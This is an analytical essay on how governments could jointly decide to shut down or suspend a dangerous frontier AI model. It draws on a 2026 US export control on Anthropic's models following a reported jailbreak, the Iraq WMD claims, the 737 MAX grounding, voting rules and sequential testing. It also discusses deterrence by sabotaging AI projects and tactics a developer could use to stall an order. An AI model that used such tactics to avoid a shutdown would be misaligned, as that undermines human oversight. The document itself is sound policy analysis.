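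Britain lost access to a model that its researchers had been studying and its hospitals had been piloting, according to Al Carns, a member of Parliament and former armed forces minister. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, also lost access. It was one of the few foreign institutions that could have confirmed the danger to other governments. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union obtained access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days. The paper argues that excluding allied institutes "weakens the evidence base" that countries would need in a shared crisis.

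The G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, but disclosed few details. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* quoted a source who said there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain.

### How the controls ended

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies and to its own foreign employees. His letter did not mention Fable, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Allied governments still had no access, so for a few days the order gave American institutions an advantage over foreign ones, whether or not anyone intended it.

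On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, according to the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic committed to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

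Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases but refuses harmless programming requests more often. It was still unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to lift the controls (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration what its criteria were for imposing and lifting such restrictions, and how it would treat developers with comparable models consistently (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

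Journalists obtained the June 12 letter, and Bloomberg published it. The government does not appear to have published the NSA's check of Amazon's findings, the results of the test on classified systems, the Commerce Department's risk evaluation or the standard it applied when it lifted the controls. Without these, another government could not determine whether the danger was real.

### The claims about Iraq's weapons

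The best-known security claim that destroyed trust concerned Iraq. In September 2002, the British government published a dossier stating that Iraq could deploy some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The next month, an American intelligence estimate concluded that Iraq had such weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program, although the State Department's analysts disagreed about the nuclear program. On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented intercepted conversations and satellite photographs to the UN Security Council. He also described mobile biological weapons laboratories, a claim that rested mainly on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom American intelligence officers had not been able to question themselves.

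UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, after a unanimous Security Council vote, and carried out more than 700 inspections before the invasion began on March 20, 2003. On March 7, Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspections, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. He added that documents describing a purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, had found no stockpiles. But Iraq had not accounted for everything it once possessed, and he estimated that the remaining work would take months.

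In 2004, the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear program in 1991. A US presidential commission found in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about these weapons. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, but it was not authorized to examine how politicians had used those conclusions. Britain's Chilcot inquiry found in 2016 that the British government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty.

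These inquiries describe serious errors and overstated confidence, which are different from inventing a threat to hide another motive. Many people still believe that the weapons were a pretext. The distinction matters less to a government judging the next warning, because honest mistakes and lies both count as false alarms. For example, one false claim might lead Belmar to expect false alarms from a once-trusted country 30 percent of the time instead of 5. That country's next warning would then raise Belmar's estimate of the probability of danger from 5 percent to only about 14 percent, compared with 49 percent before the false claim.

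This suspicion can cause a true warning to fail. In August 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus, the British government asked Parliament to support possible military action against Syria. Prime Minister David Cameron acknowledged that the Iraq episode had poisoned public opinion, and he lost the vote by 285 to 272. Less than three weeks later, UN inspectors confirmed that sarin had been used. Memories of Iraq made the government's case harder to win. But many members had other objections to a strike, so better evidence might not have changed the result.

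### Confirmation by a state with opposed interests

A government that would lose from a shutdown has little reason to support a false alarm. Suppose Corrin, the developer's home country, would confirm a real danger half the time and a false one only 2 percent of the time. If Corrin confirms Arden's accusation, the probability of danger rises from 7 percent to about 66 percent. If it refuses, the probability falls only to about 4 percent, because Corrin would refuse half the time even if the danger were real. Belmar should therefore treat a confirmation as strong evidence of danger and a refusal as weak evidence against it.

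If a second state must confirm the danger before a shutdown, states could trade confirmations. A state might endorse a false alarm in exchange for lower tariffs, or refuse to confirm a real danger until it got them. Two rivals may also share an interest in stopping a third country's developer. If the United States and China jointly accused a French company, their rivalry would be little reassurance, since both might gain from the company's closure. The confirming state therefore has to be one that would lose from that particular shutdown.

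### Equal treatment of one's own developers

Arden's accusation would also be more convincing if Arden had to suspend its own comparable models at the same time. Suppose this requirement cut its false-alarm rate from 60 percent to 15 percent, but also made it less willing to report real dangers, reducing the share it reported from 90 percent to 70 percent. An accusation would then raise the probability of danger from 5 percent to about 20 percent.

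The June order shows that whether AI models count as comparable can depend on the measure used. Anthropic compared the models' performance on the tasks in Amazon's report, while officials compared their overall hacking ability. Fable looked ordinary by the first measure and exceptional by the second. A government making an accusation could choose whichever measure spared its own companies. To prevent this, governments could set the measure and its threshold before they know which models will exceed it.

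A state could also suspend its developers' public services while its military kept using the same models. During the June withdrawal, US officials and company executives told the Financial Times that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models. A general halt can even favor an accuser that obeys it fully, because a country whose developers are a year behind loses little when everyone stops and gains time to catch up if its research continues.

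### Suspensions that expire

An expiry date limits what an accuser can gain from a false alarm, but the June order had none. If it had lapsed after fourteen days, the government would have had to present better evidence by June 26 or let both models return. On that day, Lutnick restored Mythos to selected American users but kept Fable suspended.

A two-week suspension may still be long enough for an accuser that wants commercial advantage. If it fell in the week of a launch, customers could move to a competitor, and some would stay there. An accuser could also issue a new order on slightly different grounds each time the old one expired. Governments could allow a second order only if it relied on evidence that was unavailable when the first was issued, though this would give an accuser a reason to hold some evidence back.

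After a government lifts a suspension, it can still threaten to impose another. Anthropic regained its models in exchange for commitments about future releases, and was warned that the controls could return. Those commitments may well improve safety, but a government with other aims could use the same threat to obtain lower prices or the military contract terms that a company had refused. Publishing every condition for lifting a suspension would make this harder.

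### Inspection by outsiders

The inspectors in Iraq came much closer to the truth than the governments that accused Iraq of having banned weapons. But the inspectors could not prove that no such weapons existed, and those governments did not wait for them to finish. Outside inspection therefore protects against pretexts only if governments have agreed that a suspension cannot become permanent until the inspectors report.

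In June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was already familiar with Fable and could have repeated Amazon's test within days, but the order cut off its access. Exempting foreign safety institutes would have added little risk, since their staff could have worked on isolated machines. The US government relied instead on CAISI, which belongs to the department that issued the order. At the G7 summit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum that would provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks". He too had an interest, because OpenAI might face the next order.

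An accuser can use inspectors to spy. In January 1999, American officials acknowledged that US intelligence agents had worked under cover on UN inspection teams in Iraq, which supported a complaint Iraq had made for years. An AI developer has even more to fear, since an inspector could steal the model's weights or training methods. Inspectors from a country without a leading developer would have less use for this information, but might sell or share it. The inspected side could require inspectors to run their tests on its machines and search them when they leave. It could also exaggerate the risk of spying to keep inspectors from seeing anything important.

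### A bar on profiting from the halt

Governments could bar the accusing country's companies from taking over the suspended developer's contracts or releasing a competing model during the suspension. They could also make the accuser pay compensation if a joint assessment later found no danger. Either rule would reduce the reward for a false alarm, but compensation could also discourage honest warnings from poorer countries. Paying it from a fund shared by all participating governments would discourage fewer of those warnings, but would also weaken the penalty for lying.

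Some gains are outside the accuser's control. The senators point out in their letter that the share price of a Chinese AI laboratory under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the June order. The US government is unlikely to have wanted this, and no rule binding only American companies would have prevented it. Military advantage is even harder to cancel, because it produces no revenue to confiscate. A state could also follow the rule during the halt and benefit afterward, when customers who no longer trusted the suspended developer signed with its competitor.

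### When a developer cries pretext

Even when a shutdown order is justified, the developer has a strong incentive to call it a pretext. If nearly all developers would do so whether or not their models were dangerous, the complaint is almost no evidence about the danger. Other governments should look at what the developer lets them check.

Anthropic named the models that it said could reproduce the jailbreak's results, so anyone with Amazon's report and access to those models could have repeated the comparison. If other models can do the same, singling out Fable may have been unfair, but that doesn't mean Fable was safe. All the models might be too dangerous, and consistent treatment could then mean suspending more of them.

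An unscrupulous company could pick a public fight with a minister so that any later shutdown order would look like revenge. Once the order arrived, the company could demand that the government publish evidence from a secret source, knowing that this was impossible, and present the refusal as proof of bad faith. It could also ask a court to rule on the government's motive before any suspension took effect, while the model kept running.

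Governments can make these tactics much less effective by examining the danger and the motive separately. The suspension would take effect at once, and outside institutes would test the model while a court heard the complaint about motive. In June, Anthropic complied within hours and argued afterward. As *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes, Amodei had recently written that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but had also called for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The senators want affected companies to have notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines for a decision and a way to appeal. If those rights were guaranteed, a developer that still refused outside testing would struggle to persuade other governments that the order was a pretext.

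## How separate national judgments become a joint decision

Governments that accept the evidence and trust one another's motives still need a rule for turning their separate judgments into a single shutdown order. That rule determines how much proof a joint shutdown requires, even if no agreement mentions a standard of proof.

### Five states with one estimate

Suppose five states agree on the probability that a model will cause a disaster, but will vote to suspend it only when that probability reaches 2, 5, 10, 30 and 60 percent respectively. The threshold of the state that casts the last necessary vote then becomes the threshold for the whole group.

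| Rule | Effective standard | Likelihood ratio needed, starting from 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Any one state can order it | 2% | 2 |
| Simple majority | 10% | 11 |
| Four of the five | 30% | 42 |
| A core pair, with thresholds of 5% and 30%, must both agree | 30% | 42 |
| Unanimity | 60% | 149 |

A failed test with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the estimate from 1 to about 9 percent, and two states would vote for suspension. A second, independent failure would raise it to about 50 percent. That would be enough for a majority or the core pair, but unanimity would require a third failure.

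Under unanimity, a new member can raise the standard but never lower it. If a sixth state joined with a threshold of 80 percent, all six would have to wait until that threshold was met.

The other states could also try to lower the reluctant state's threshold, which is the cost of a shutdown divided by the loss it would prevent. If they paid for backup systems that halved that state's costs, its threshold would fall from 60 to 30 percent, and so would the standard for a unanimous decision. That might be quicker than finding evidence three and a half times as strong.

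Requiring a vote to block a decision, instead of a vote to approve it, has an even larger effect. Since 1995, members of the World Trade Organization have had to accept a dispute ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. Under a similar rule for AI, any one state could start a two-week suspension, which would continue unless all five voted to end it. The standard would fall from 60 to 2 percent, though few governments would accept such a rule for a permanent closure.

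### When the estimates differ

In practice, the five states would probably disagree about the danger as well. In this example, they vote once on their own estimates and once after adopting the average, which is about 14 percent:

| Threshold | Own estimate | Vote on own estimate | Vote on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | No | Yes |
| 5% | 8% | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 4% | No | Yes |
| 30% | 35% | Yes | No |
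| 60% | 20% | No | No |

If the governments vote on their own estimates, the core pair approves the suspension but a majority does not. If they confer first and adopt the average of their estimates, a majority approves it but the core pair does not. Conferring can therefore reverse the result without any new evidence about the model, whether the rule requires approval by the core pair or by a majority.

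Averaging is reasonable when states have read the same evidence differently, but it wastes information when they have different evidence. Suppose each of the five states starts at 1 percent, runs its own independent test, and sees the model fail, a result ten times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. If none of them shares its result, each puts the danger at 9 percent, and only two vote for suspension. If they all shared their results, each would put the danger at 99.9 percent, and all five would vote for suspension. Sharing the evidence would matter far more here than changing the voting rule.

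Requiring unanimity can also protect less against a mistaken shutdown than it appears to. Under that rule, a state's vote affects the result only if all the others vote for shutdown, so its delegate may assume that they have strong evidence and ignore national tests that found no problem. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that jurors who reason this way can convict innocent defendants more often under unanimity than under majority rule.

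### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators faced a similar decision in March 2019 and did not vote on it. A Boeing 737 MAX had crashed off Indonesia the previous October, killing 189 people, after an automated system repeatedly pushed its nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots how to respond while Boeing worked on a software fix. In December 2018, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that without a fix the fleet might have about fifteen fatal crashes over its lifetime.

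**Sunday, March 10.** An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

On **Monday, March 11**, China became the first country to ground the plane. Its regulator pointed out that both aircraft were nearly new and had crashed soon after takeoff, and cited its zero-tolerance policy on safety hazards. Indonesia followed. The FAA told other regulators that it had no data to draw conclusions from. Searchers found the flight recorders that day.

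On **Tuesday, March 12**, Singapore, Australia, Britain, Germany and France stopped the flights, and by evening the European Union's aviation agency had done so for all its members. Britain said it lacked information from the flight recorder and was acting as a precaution. That evening Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, said its review had found no systemic problem and no basis for a grounding, and that no other regulator had supplied data that would justify one.

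On Wednesday, March 13, Canada's transport minister, Marc Garneau, closed Canadian airspace to the plane after his experts examined new satellite tracking data. The Ethiopian plane had climbed and dipped much as the Indonesian one had. Garneau said the similarity was unproven but had crossed a threshold. The United States grounded the plane a few hours later, citing the refined satellite data and a piece of wreckage that indicated how the Ethiopian plane's controls had been set.

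The United States acted about three and a half days after the crash. Nobody yet had data from the flight recorders, which reached investigators in France on March 14.

The regulators had disagreed mainly about what evidence would justify grounding the plane. China considered two similar crashes enough, whereas the FAA wanted a sign that they had a common cause. China's evidence was stronger than it may seem, because the 737 MAX had made only about 650,000 flights. An airliner that averages one fatal crash per 5 million flights would have less than a 1 percent chance of crashing twice in that many flights.

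Both countries also had interests at stake. The FAA had certified the plane, and Boeing's chief executive called President Trump on March 12 to vouch for it. China was in a trade war with the United States and was developing a competing airliner. But Chinese airlines had 96 of the planes, compared with 74 in the United States, so China's order was expensive for them. Investigators later found that the same automated system had contributed to both crashes.

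Regulators also set their own standards for letting the plane return to service. The FAA cleared it in November 2020 and the European Union in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

### How copying can look like new evidence

By the time Canada grounded the 737 MAX, dozens of countries had already done so, but most had no evidence beyond what China had when it acted on Monday. A minister who counted each grounding as a separate finding would have greatly overestimated how much regulators had learned since Monday.

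Economists call the extreme version an information cascade (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change*, 1992). It can arise even when every government reasons correctly. Suppose ten governments start with a 5 percent estimate that an AI model is dangerous, and each would suspend it if that estimate reached 10 percent. Each runs its own test, which raises an alarm 80 percent of the time if the model is dangerous and 20 percent of the time if it is safe. They decide in turn, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the earlier test results.

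The first government gets an alarm, which raises its estimate of the danger to 17 percent, so it suspends the model. The second also gets an alarm, which raises its estimate to 46 percent, and it suspends the model too. The third gets a clean result, but it infers two alarms from the earlier decisions, so its estimate is still 17 percent and it also suspends the model. The other seven make the same inference and suspend the model whatever their own tests show. An observer who assumed that ten suspensions meant ten alarms would estimate the danger at above 99.99 percent, but only two alarms can be inferred from the decisions, which justifies an estimate of 46 percent.

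Copying can also hide a real danger. If the first government gets a clean result and does nothing, an alarm at the second only brings its estimate of the risk back to 5 percent, so it does nothing either. No later government has reason to act on its own alarm. Even if the next four tests all raised alarms, the model would keep running, although the five results together would imply a 77 percent chance of danger. A dangerous model would avoid shutdown in this way at least one time in five.

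Governments could prevent most of this by sharing test results as well as decisions, and by having each safety institute record its estimate before it sees the others'. They could also ask each country that joins a coalition what evidence it has added. If countries had been asked this when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, Canada could have pointed to its analysis of the satellite data, while Britain would have said that it was taking a precaution. Many of the countries that expelled Russian diplomats over the Salisbury poisoning would have had to cite Britain's assessment.

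A government can have good reasons to join others in a shutdown even when their decisions provide little or no evidence of danger. One reason is blame. A regulator that alone keeps a plane flying after others have grounded it will be blamed for the next crash. With AI, each additional state may also make a shutdown more effective, so the remaining states need less evidence of danger to justify joining.

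### Where aviation differs from AI

By grounding the 737 MAX in 2019, China could protect people in its own airspace regardless of what the United States decided. Other countries that acted early also got most of the benefit of their own decisions. A government that acts first on AI may bear the full burden and gain little until others join, because agents running abroad may still attack a country that has blocked the model at home.

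Regulators also knew exactly which planes to ground. Every 737 MAX had a registration and a known operator, and nobody could copy one overnight. Airlines already had procedures for switching to other planes, though doing so was expensive. Most important, the regulators were responding to two crashes. If governments had to suspend an AI model because of a forecast, the cautious ones would have no evidence comparable to the wreckage that helped change the FAA's position.

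An AI case could be easier in one respect, because a developer that cooperates can share logs within hours, whereas investigators waited days for the recorders to reach a laboratory.

### The UN Security Council

The Security Council is the only existing body that could order a shutdown binding on nearly every country. It would first have to determine that there is a threat to international peace, and the UN Charter sets no standard of proof for that decision. It could then require states to cut economic relations or communications, among other measures short of force. It can act fast. In August 1990 it condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened.

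A binding order from the UN Security Council needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. Permanent members can also abstain, so the evidence only has to be strong enough that none of them vetoes the order. China and Russia abstained in March 2011, when the Council authorized force in Libya. But the United States and China could each veto an order against their own developers, because the UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement.

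A veto cannot prevent the UN Security Council from meeting, because procedural decisions need only the votes of any nine members. If a veto blocks the shutdown order itself, the General Assembly can meet in an emergency session within 24 hours, but it can only recommend a shutdown.

On September 23, 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which called the meeting, argued that AI spreads expertise useful for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, which would bring the subject within the Council's responsibilities. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that the United States and China remain divided over whether AI needs global guardrails.

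The experts and executives who spoke at the UN meeting wanted to improve the evidence available to governments. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted systems for quickly reporting and classifying incidents, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed ways for states to do their own assessments of advanced models. These measures would help governments reach a shared estimate of the risk, but governments would still have different thresholds for shutting a system down.

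The permanent members were further apart. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write common rules within the UN, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and equal attention to development and safety. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls and any dialogue to proceed by consensus. If a shutdown also required consensus, it would happen only once the participant with the highest threshold agreed.

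Speeches about general policy are weak evidence of how these governments would vote in an emergency. Kratsios spoke against a pause three months after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. A government that opposes slowing the whole industry might still agree to suspend one system, especially a foreign one.

### The September 2026 leaders' call

Two days before the Council met, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". It also calls for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents.

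The list of signatories grew after publication. At the launch on September 21, it had 22 leaders from 20 countries, including the president of the European Commission (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa were among them. The next day, Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the Commission (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, and Russia was not on the launch list. The appeal remains open to other leaders, so the total may have risen since.

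Without the United States and China, the new body would lack the governments most likely to have early evidence about an unreleased model. Its members could still compare tests of public models and restrict those models in their own markets. The EU already has a legal way to restrict them.

The leaders' appeal does not specify which capabilities matter, who would measure them or what vote would follow a meeting. The lack of a voting rule may matter least at first. Convening states takes little effort, so any member could be allowed to call a meeting on weak evidence, even if the members later required much stronger evidence for a shutdown. Under World Health Organization rules, the director-general can declare an international health emergency after hearing from an expert committee, without a vote by states. The appeal proposes no comparable official for AI.

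IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), an earlier proposal from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, gives more detail about what should happen before a crisis. It recommends an international body that brings together national safety authorities to agree on model registration, incident reporting and tripwires, and to prepare a global contingency plan. The people who call an emergency meeting would then already have worked together on the evidence.

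Other governments have different hosts in mind. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) recommends a framework centered on the United Nations. Stanciuc reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during his country's presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States, China and India. Having several forums could be useful before an emergency, but during an emergency a government that expected to lose the argument in one forum could insist on moving it to another.

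France signed a later declaration, the Paris Call of November 9, with Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven other companies also signed, promising shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but that the text sets no shared limits on risk. The signatories would therefore have a way to stop a model but no agreed level of danger at which to use it.

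### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A state that cannot persuade others may try to stop a foreign project by itself. The threat of such action is the basis of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI.

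A state may fear that a rival will use very powerful AI to dominate other states, or will lose control of it. If it sees the rival's project approaching success, it could sabotage the project. It might first have insiders tamper with the work or use cyberattacks to disrupt training runs, and ultimately bomb the data centers. If each side expects this response, neither should try to gain dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think major powers are already in roughly this position, because large AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage. To make it more stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and consider mutual inspections.

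In the five-state example, MAIM resembles the rule that any one state can order a shutdown, because the most easily alarmed state with the means to attack would set the threshold. Fear of retaliation would raise that threshold somewhat. In the earlier cost example, the threshold for a $20 billion suspension was 2 percent. Adding $80 billion in expected damage from retaliation would raise it to 10 percent, still far below the 60 percent that unanimity requires.

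Mistakes also become more likely as more states acquire the means to attack. If five states each have an independent 5 percent chance of misreading a harmless project as an intolerable threat, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one will. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

Critics doubt that states could agree on, or even see, the point at which sabotage becomes justified. AI capabilities improve gradually inside a company, whereas a missile launch is a distinct event. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a state could miss a breakthrough or mistake ordinary progress for one. Abecassis (2025) similarly argues in *Refining MAIM* that a red line works only if rivals can detect a crossing in time to respond.

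Sabotage can be hard to recognize. While training its Llama 3 model, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, mostly from faulty hardware. A quiet attack might be mistaken for another hardware failure, in which case it would deter nobody. An ordinary failure during a diplomatic crisis might look like an attack and provoke retaliation.

The result could be a war that neither side wanted. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to build AI that matches the best humans at every mental task. They consider it especially plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use such AI for domination. But they think carefully designed deterrence measures might be safer than racing.

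In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer the critics by arguing that deterrence does not need a sharp line. Nuclear powers have lived with ambiguous lines, and uncertainty can make a rival more cautious. States can also clarify their limits through talks and watch for large changes, such as a project handing its AI research over to AI. A big project has many employees and conspicuous facilities, which give spies several ways to monitor it. They add that the alternatives have problems too, since a treaty also depends on seeing what rivals are doing.

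The last point is fair, but a suspension ordered on bad evidence is reversible, unlike a missile strike. The proposed warning sign is also hard to interpret, even for METR's researchers, who have inside access to Anthropic, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know less.

The threat of sabotage could make a joint decision easier to reach. A state that would normally suspend an AI system only if it saw at least a 60 percent chance that the system was dangerous might accept a suspension at 10 percent if it expected a rival to attack its data centers otherwise. A rival that did not believe in the danger and only wanted to slow the project could use the same threat just as effectively.

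## How the standard of proof sets the delay

Governments that demand more proof usually act later, because each piece of evidence takes time to gather. The length of the delay depends on how informative each piece is, and the damage done in the meantime depends on how fast the harm grows.

### From findings to days

Suppose officials think there is a 1 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and investigators then produce one independent finding every two days. Each finding is three times as likely to appear if the model is dangerous as if it is not (a likelihood ratio of 3).

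The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A 1 percent chance means odds of 1 to 99, and each finding triples the first number. After three findings the odds are 27 to 99, a probability of about 21 percent. If the harm also doubles every two days, it doubles once for each finding:

| Standard of proof | Findings needed | Probability reached | Days | Growth in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 21% | 6 | 8 times |
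| 50% | 5 | 71% | 10 | 32 times |
| 95% | 7 | 96% | 14 | 128 times |

Raising the standard of proof from 10 to 95 percent adds only eight days of delay, but by then the harm is sixteen times as large. The delay matters less when harm does not compound. If officials fear a single attack that is equally likely on any day, waiting two weeks is only about twice as risky as waiting one.

Better evidence can save as much time as a lower standard of proof. If each finding had a likelihood ratio of 10, investigators would pass both the 10 and 50 percent thresholds in four days and the 95 percent threshold in eight. A government with good tests could therefore require 95 percent and wait only two days longer than a government with weak tests that required 10 percent.

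Real findings will not all agree. A clean result with a likelihood ratio of one third cancels one alarming result, so it adds four days, two for the clean result itself and two for another alarming result to offset it. With one clean result, the 50 percent standard takes 14 days to meet instead of 10, and the harm grows 128 times instead of 32.

Overlapping findings cause longer delays. Suppose each finding after the first partly repeats earlier ones, so that its ratio is only 1.5. Investigators then need 10, 20 and 34 days to meet the three standards. Some standards may be impossible to meet. If there is a 2 percent chance that a flaw in a shared test program would make a safe model fail every time, repeating the test can never give a combined ratio above 50. The probability of danger then stays below 34 percent, so governments that require 50 percent will wait indefinitely unless someone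 builds a different test.

### Wald's sequential test

Investigators also need a rule for deciding when a model is safe enough to leave alone. The statistician Abraham Wald designed a method for both this decision and the decision to raise the alarm in April 1943, according to *Testing randomness* (2019), and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). After each finding, investigators multiply a running product by the finding's likelihood ratio. They raise the alarm if the product reaches an upper limit, clear the model if it falls to a lower limit, and otherwise keep gathering evidence.

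The limits depend on how many mistakes officials will accept. Let α be the share of safe models that the test wrongly flags, and β the share of dangerous models that it misses. Wald's limits are

upper = (1 − β) / α  and  lower = β / (1 − α)

If officials accept 5 percent for each mistake, the limits are 19 and 1/19. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whether or not the danger is real. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) notes that the formulas for the limits are only approximate, because the last observation usually carries the total past the limit. If each observation multiplies the total by 3, the total goes from 9 to 27 and passes 19.

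To see the trade-off, imagine a test that a dangerous model fails 75 percent of the time and a safe model fails 25 percent of the time. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and a pass has a ratio of one third. Investigators run one independent test every two days. They clear the model once passes outnumber failures by three, and recommend a shutdown once failures outnumber passes by the number in the second column:

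| Standard of proof | Lead in failures | Safe models wrongly stopped | Dangerous models missed | Average time to decide on a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 11 days |
| 50% | 5 | 0.4% | 3.7% | 19 days |
| 95% | 7 | 0.04% | 3.7% | 27 days |

These averages are almost twice the 6, 10 and 14 days in the earlier example, because even a dangerous model passes one test in four.

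The higher standards reduce false alarms, but more harm accumulates while investigators work. They hardly change the share of dangerous models that officials miss, which depends mainly on the lower limit. If investigators working to the 50 percent standard cleared a model when passes led by two instead of three, they would finish investigating a safe model in about 8 days instead of 12 but miss 11 percent of dangerous models.

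In this example, only 100 of 10,000 investigated models would be dangerous, so even a false-alarm rate of 3.6 percent would stop more safe models than dangerous ones. The 10 percent standard would stop 96 dangerous models and 354 safe ones, nearly four false alarms for each real danger. The 50 percent standard would stop 39 safe models, and the 95 percent standard would stop 4.

Four false alarms could be acceptable if officials order suspensions, but too many if they order permanent closures. Under the cost estimates used earlier, stopping a dangerous model would save $1 trillion. For each dangerous model they stopped, officials would spend less than $100 billion on suspensions at $20 billion each, or about $2.3 trillion on permanent closures at $500 billion each.

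Wald's method minimizes the number of observations but doesn't account for the growth of harm while investigators wait. If harm is doubling, officials have reason to lower the upper limit as the days pass. The method also requires investigators to know how often safe and dangerous models fail the test, and they rarely know this for a new kind of AI system.

### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

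The World Health Organization (WHO) faces the same trade-off when a disease may be spreading. Under the International Health Regulations, a government that finds an outbreak must notify WHO if at least two of four conditions are met: the effect on public health is serious, the event is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk of international spread, and there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. Governments must report a few diseases, such as smallpox, in every case.

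WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the deadlines. A government has 24 hours after its assessment to notify WHO. If WHO hears of an outbreak from someone else, it asks the government concerned, which has 24 hours to reply and share the information it has. The director-general then consults that government about declaring an international emergency. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the director-general takes advice from a committee of experts and decides. The affected government can argue against a declaration but cannot veto it.

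WHO's standard for declaring an emergency is fairly low. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through international spread, and "potentially" require a coordinated response. WHO can use a low standard partly because the measures it then recommends are not binding and expire after three months unless it extends them.

Even so, WHO has been slow. Guinea and Liberia identified the Ebola virus in March 2014. Doctors Without Borders warned about the outbreak for months, according to PBS's *Ebola Outbreak Exposed “Organizational Failings” at WHO*, but WHO did not declare an emergency until August 8, when about 1,000 people had died. The West African epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. The independent Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015) found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration.

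More laboratory proof would not have helped in 2014, because scientists had already identified the virus. An emergency declaration can also be expensive for the affected countries. The panel found that many governments restricted travel more than WHO advised, which hurt the countries fighting the disease. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) argues against punishing those governments, because failures by WHO and the affected states had given them reasons to ignore the rules. If so, a slow joint response encourages the separate national measures it is meant to prevent.

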